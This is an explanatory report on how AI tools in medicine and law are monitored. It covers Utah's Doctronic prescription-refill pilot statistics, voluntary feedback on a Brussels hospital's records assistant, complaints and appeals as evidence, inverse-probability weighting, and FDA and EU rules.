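The state published results for the first five months in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician. The reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of these renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

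A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. When approval by either physician counted, the share of renewals judged appropriate rose from 91 to 97 per cent. This method could only raise the figure, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. A fairer test would also get a second opinion on a random sample of those renewals.

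Neither figure would meet the 98 per cent that Utah requires of Legion, though the comparison is rough because the two pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If physicians disagree that often about routine renewals, 98 per cent may be an unrealistic threshold for any system.

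Physicians judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about. The chair of the medical board told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might have developed a stomach ulcer, which makes bleeding more dangerous. The original drug list also included flecainide, the heart drug that raised deaths in the CAST trial, so the AI would need to find out whether the patient had recently had a heart attack.

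About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic gave the office its own analyses, which rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. In a test, outside specialists found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. Physicians approved every prescription, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Even if 250 patients had no serious incidents, the true rate could still be about 1.2 per cent.

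The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures to later stages. The contract's benchmarks cover agreement, referrals, speed and patient satisfaction, but not health outcomes, though its third stage includes an annual review of clinical outcomes.

That stage will also make rare errors harder to find. Suppose five of 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous. A 5 per cent sample has about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one, and a 10 per cent sample about 41 per cent. Reviewers could improve their chances by checking a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company plans to sample only 10 per cent of cases in the second stage, whereas the contract requires physicians to review them all.

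Changes to the system can make earlier reviews less relevant. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the AI to approve more renewals, and it hopes to add injectable drugs. Mello calls such gradual expansion "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the company makes the AI less cautious, the 91 per cent agreement will apply to a version that patients no longer use, so physicians should start reviewing every case again.

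Utah has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data and has removed one drug from the list. In October 2026, the state announced three more medical pilots, each starting with clinicians checking the AI's work (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). It is also setting up a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One of the new pilots, August AI's renewal service, will begin with lower-risk drugs.

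### Why voluntary feedback is weak evidence

Most organisations rely on users to report problems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how this worked at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital gave staff an AI assistant that searches and summarises patients' records, and let them rate any answer, choose a reason and add a comment.

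In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8 per cent), liking 25 and disliking 22. The share of unsatisfactory answers could have been anywhere from about 3 per cent, if all the unrated answers were satisfactory, to 97 per cent, if none were. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the ratings don't show where.

The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, but the volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot. Griot and colleagues suggest that people report less once a tool becomes routine, so fewer complaints may not mean that the assistant has improved. Busy clinicians have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough, and they can't report an error they haven't noticed.

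The ratings were also unreliable. One physician approved an answer but commented that it had misdescribed an eye operation. Another praised the assistant for suggesting tuberculosis, which the team had not considered, but nobody had tested for it yet. The only reported fabrication was a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which was true, although nobody had written it in the record.

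Feedback is more useful for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. Comments in Brussels showed that the assistant couldn't find some pathology results. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), engineers used 107 comments to correct a clinical assistant. The share of comments that reported errors fell from 78.6 per cent in September to 30 per cent in December. The repairs probably helped, but the share would also fall if frustrated users stopped commenting.

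Other deployments have similar gaps. Users rated 13 per cent of the chats in *ClinQueryAgent* (2026), a system that answers questions about groups of patients. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), 100 users rated the quality of a record-search tool 4 out of 5 on average, but the researchers did not compare these ratings with logs of what the tool had done.

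Systematic review gives a clearer picture. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (2024), doctors and patient coordinators checked an older chatbot's answers and corrected 18 per cent of them, mostly by adding information. The Brussels hospital could have experts check a random sample of 200 answers. If 10 per cent were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The hospital would learn far more from this sample than from thousands of unrated conversations.

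The hospital has a good procedure for changing models. It records which version produced each answer and tests a new model on exam questions and internal tasks. Selected physicians then use the model for a fixed period before the hospital releases or rejects it.

### Complaints, appeals and malpractice claims

Complaints and lawsuits provide stronger evidence about individual cases because someone investigates what happened. But they take longer and cover a small, unrepresentative share of decisions.

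| Signal | Typical delay | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Weeks to about a year | Obvious mistakes, delays and poor explanations | Harm that the patient or client does not recognise |
| Appeal | About a month for many insurance refusals, most of a year in court | Whether a second decision-maker disagrees | Decisions that nobody contests |
| Malpractice claim | About five years from injury to the end of the claim | Serious harm and detailed evidence about its cause | Most injuries caused by negligence |

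The number of claims against users of an AI tool is a poor estimate of how often the tool causes harm, because many injured people never file a claim and some claims don't involve an error. In a study of New York hospitals published in 1991, Localio and colleagues found that only eight of the 280 patients whom reviewers judged to have been injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. In a 2006 review, Studdert and colleagues judged that 37 per cent of claims did not involve an error.

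Appeals also give an incomplete record of errors. The health research organisation KFF found that patients in private American Medicare plans appealed about 12 per cent of refusals to authorise treatment in 2023, and insurers reversed about 82 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the other refusals were probably wrong less often. Some of them were surely wrong too, but the appeals don't show how many. A court may also decide an appeal on procedural grounds, without settling whether the original advice was sound.

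People can be satisfied with poor advice. A supplier with a badly drafted liability cap has no reason to complain until a customer sues.

A single serious complaint can still justify withdrawing a tool. If an investigation shows that the AI doubled a dose because it confused two units, the hospital should stop using the tool until someone fixes the fault, even if the hospital doesn't know the tool's error rate.

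### Estimating an untried policy from old decisions

Good records can also help an organisation estimate how a different policy would have worked. *Inverse-probability weighting* does this by giving more weight to past cases in which someone happened to make an unusual choice:

estimated average result = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (mᵢyᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

Here n is the number of past cases, and yᵢ is the result of case i. The term mᵢ is 1 if the new policy would choose the option taken in that case, and 0 otherwise. The term eᵢ is the probability that the old policy would take that option, and Σ is the sum over all n cases.

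Suppose a law firm collects unpaid invoices for the software supplier. Its old system chose at random whether to phone a customer or send a formal letter. It phoned 80 per cent of customers with small invoices and 50 per cent of those with large ones. The firm wants to know what would happen if it always phoned about small invoices and sent letters about large ones.

| Invoice | Option taken | Probability of that option | Money recovered | New policy | Weighted result |
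|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Phone call | 0.8 | £600 | Phone call | £600 ÷ 0.8 = £750 |
| Small | Letter | 0.2 | £300 | Phone call | £0 |
| Large | Phone call | 0.5 | £500 | Letter | £0 |
| Large | Letter | 0.5 | £1,000 | Letter | £1,000 ÷ 0.5 = £2,000 |

The old policy recovered an average of £600. The estimate for the new one is £2,750 ÷ 4, or £687.50. The last case counts twice because, on average, the old system sent letters to half of the customers with large invoices and phoned the other half. Four cases are far too few for a real decision. If the last customer had paid nothing, the estimate would have fallen to £187.50.

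The method works only if, for every kind of case, the old policy sometimes chose the option the new one would choose. If the firm had never sent letters about large invoices, its records could not show how well those letters work. If it had sent them 1 per cent of the time, each letter would count 100 times, and a few lucky results could dominate the estimate.

The firm also has to know the probabilities. Here the software set them, but when staff choose for themselves, they may have reasons they don't record. If staff sent letters mainly to customers who sounded evasive on the phone, letters would look less effective than they are.

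An organisation can prepare for this analysis by having software choose randomly between acceptable options in a small share of cases and recording the probability of each option. A hospital could vary the timing of follow-up calls this way, but it could not randomly give some patients a drug that its doctors consider unsafe.

### What regulators require for medical AI

American law requires makers of medical devices, which include some AI software, to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning of them. These reports depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the software. The rule does not generally require companies to measure whether patients do better.

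Much medical AI falls outside the FDA's oversight. In 2016 Congress excluded purely administrative software, as well as some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance, further relaxing its approach to some tools that offer only one recommendation.

Doctronic deals directly with patients, so it does not fit the exclusion for software that advises professionals. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its rules and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Monitoring of the pilot therefore depends mainly on the contract with the state. Doctronic must send monthly reports and disclose any harmful outcome "of which Participant becomes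 aware", so the state may never learn of harm that patients don't report.

European law requires companies that sell medical devices to actively collect data on a device's performance throughout its life and normally to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Brussels hospital built its assistant for its own use and, according to Griot and colleagues, notified the Belgian regulator under a special rule for in-house devices. That rule requires a hospital to review its experience with the device and correct faults, but exempts it from most of a commercial manufacturer's duties. The hospital's pilot collected no data on patients' outcomes.

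The EU's AI Act will add a duty to monitor high-risk AI throughout its life. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and until August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Even where monitoring exists, it often does not measure outcomes. The JAMA Summit report on AI (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) found that most standards for responsible AI focus on safety or on whether institutions follow procedures, rather than on whether patients' health improves. It recommends better measurement tools, a national data system for studying AI in use, and incentives for hospitals and companies to evaluate their products.

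### Legal and strategic advice

There appears to be no general duty to track the outcomes of AI-assisted legal advice. The American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI and the new court rules on citations concern checking work before a lawyer relies on it. The AI Act's high-risk category covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not a law firm's use of AI to draft a liability clause.

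Utah has come closest to an exception. In 2020 its Supreme Court created a programme that lets approved companies offer legal services in ways the ordinary rules forbid, including through software. The companies must report data on their services and complaints, and the regulator looks for harms such as a wrong legal result or a failure to use a legal right. These reports can reveal problems within months, but they share the weaknesses of other complaints, and the programme does not cover ordinary law firms.

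A company has to arrange its own follow-up on strategic advice. The board can ask the AI supplier to notify it of model changes and to keep the records until the last review date. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems, but the board's second review is three years away.
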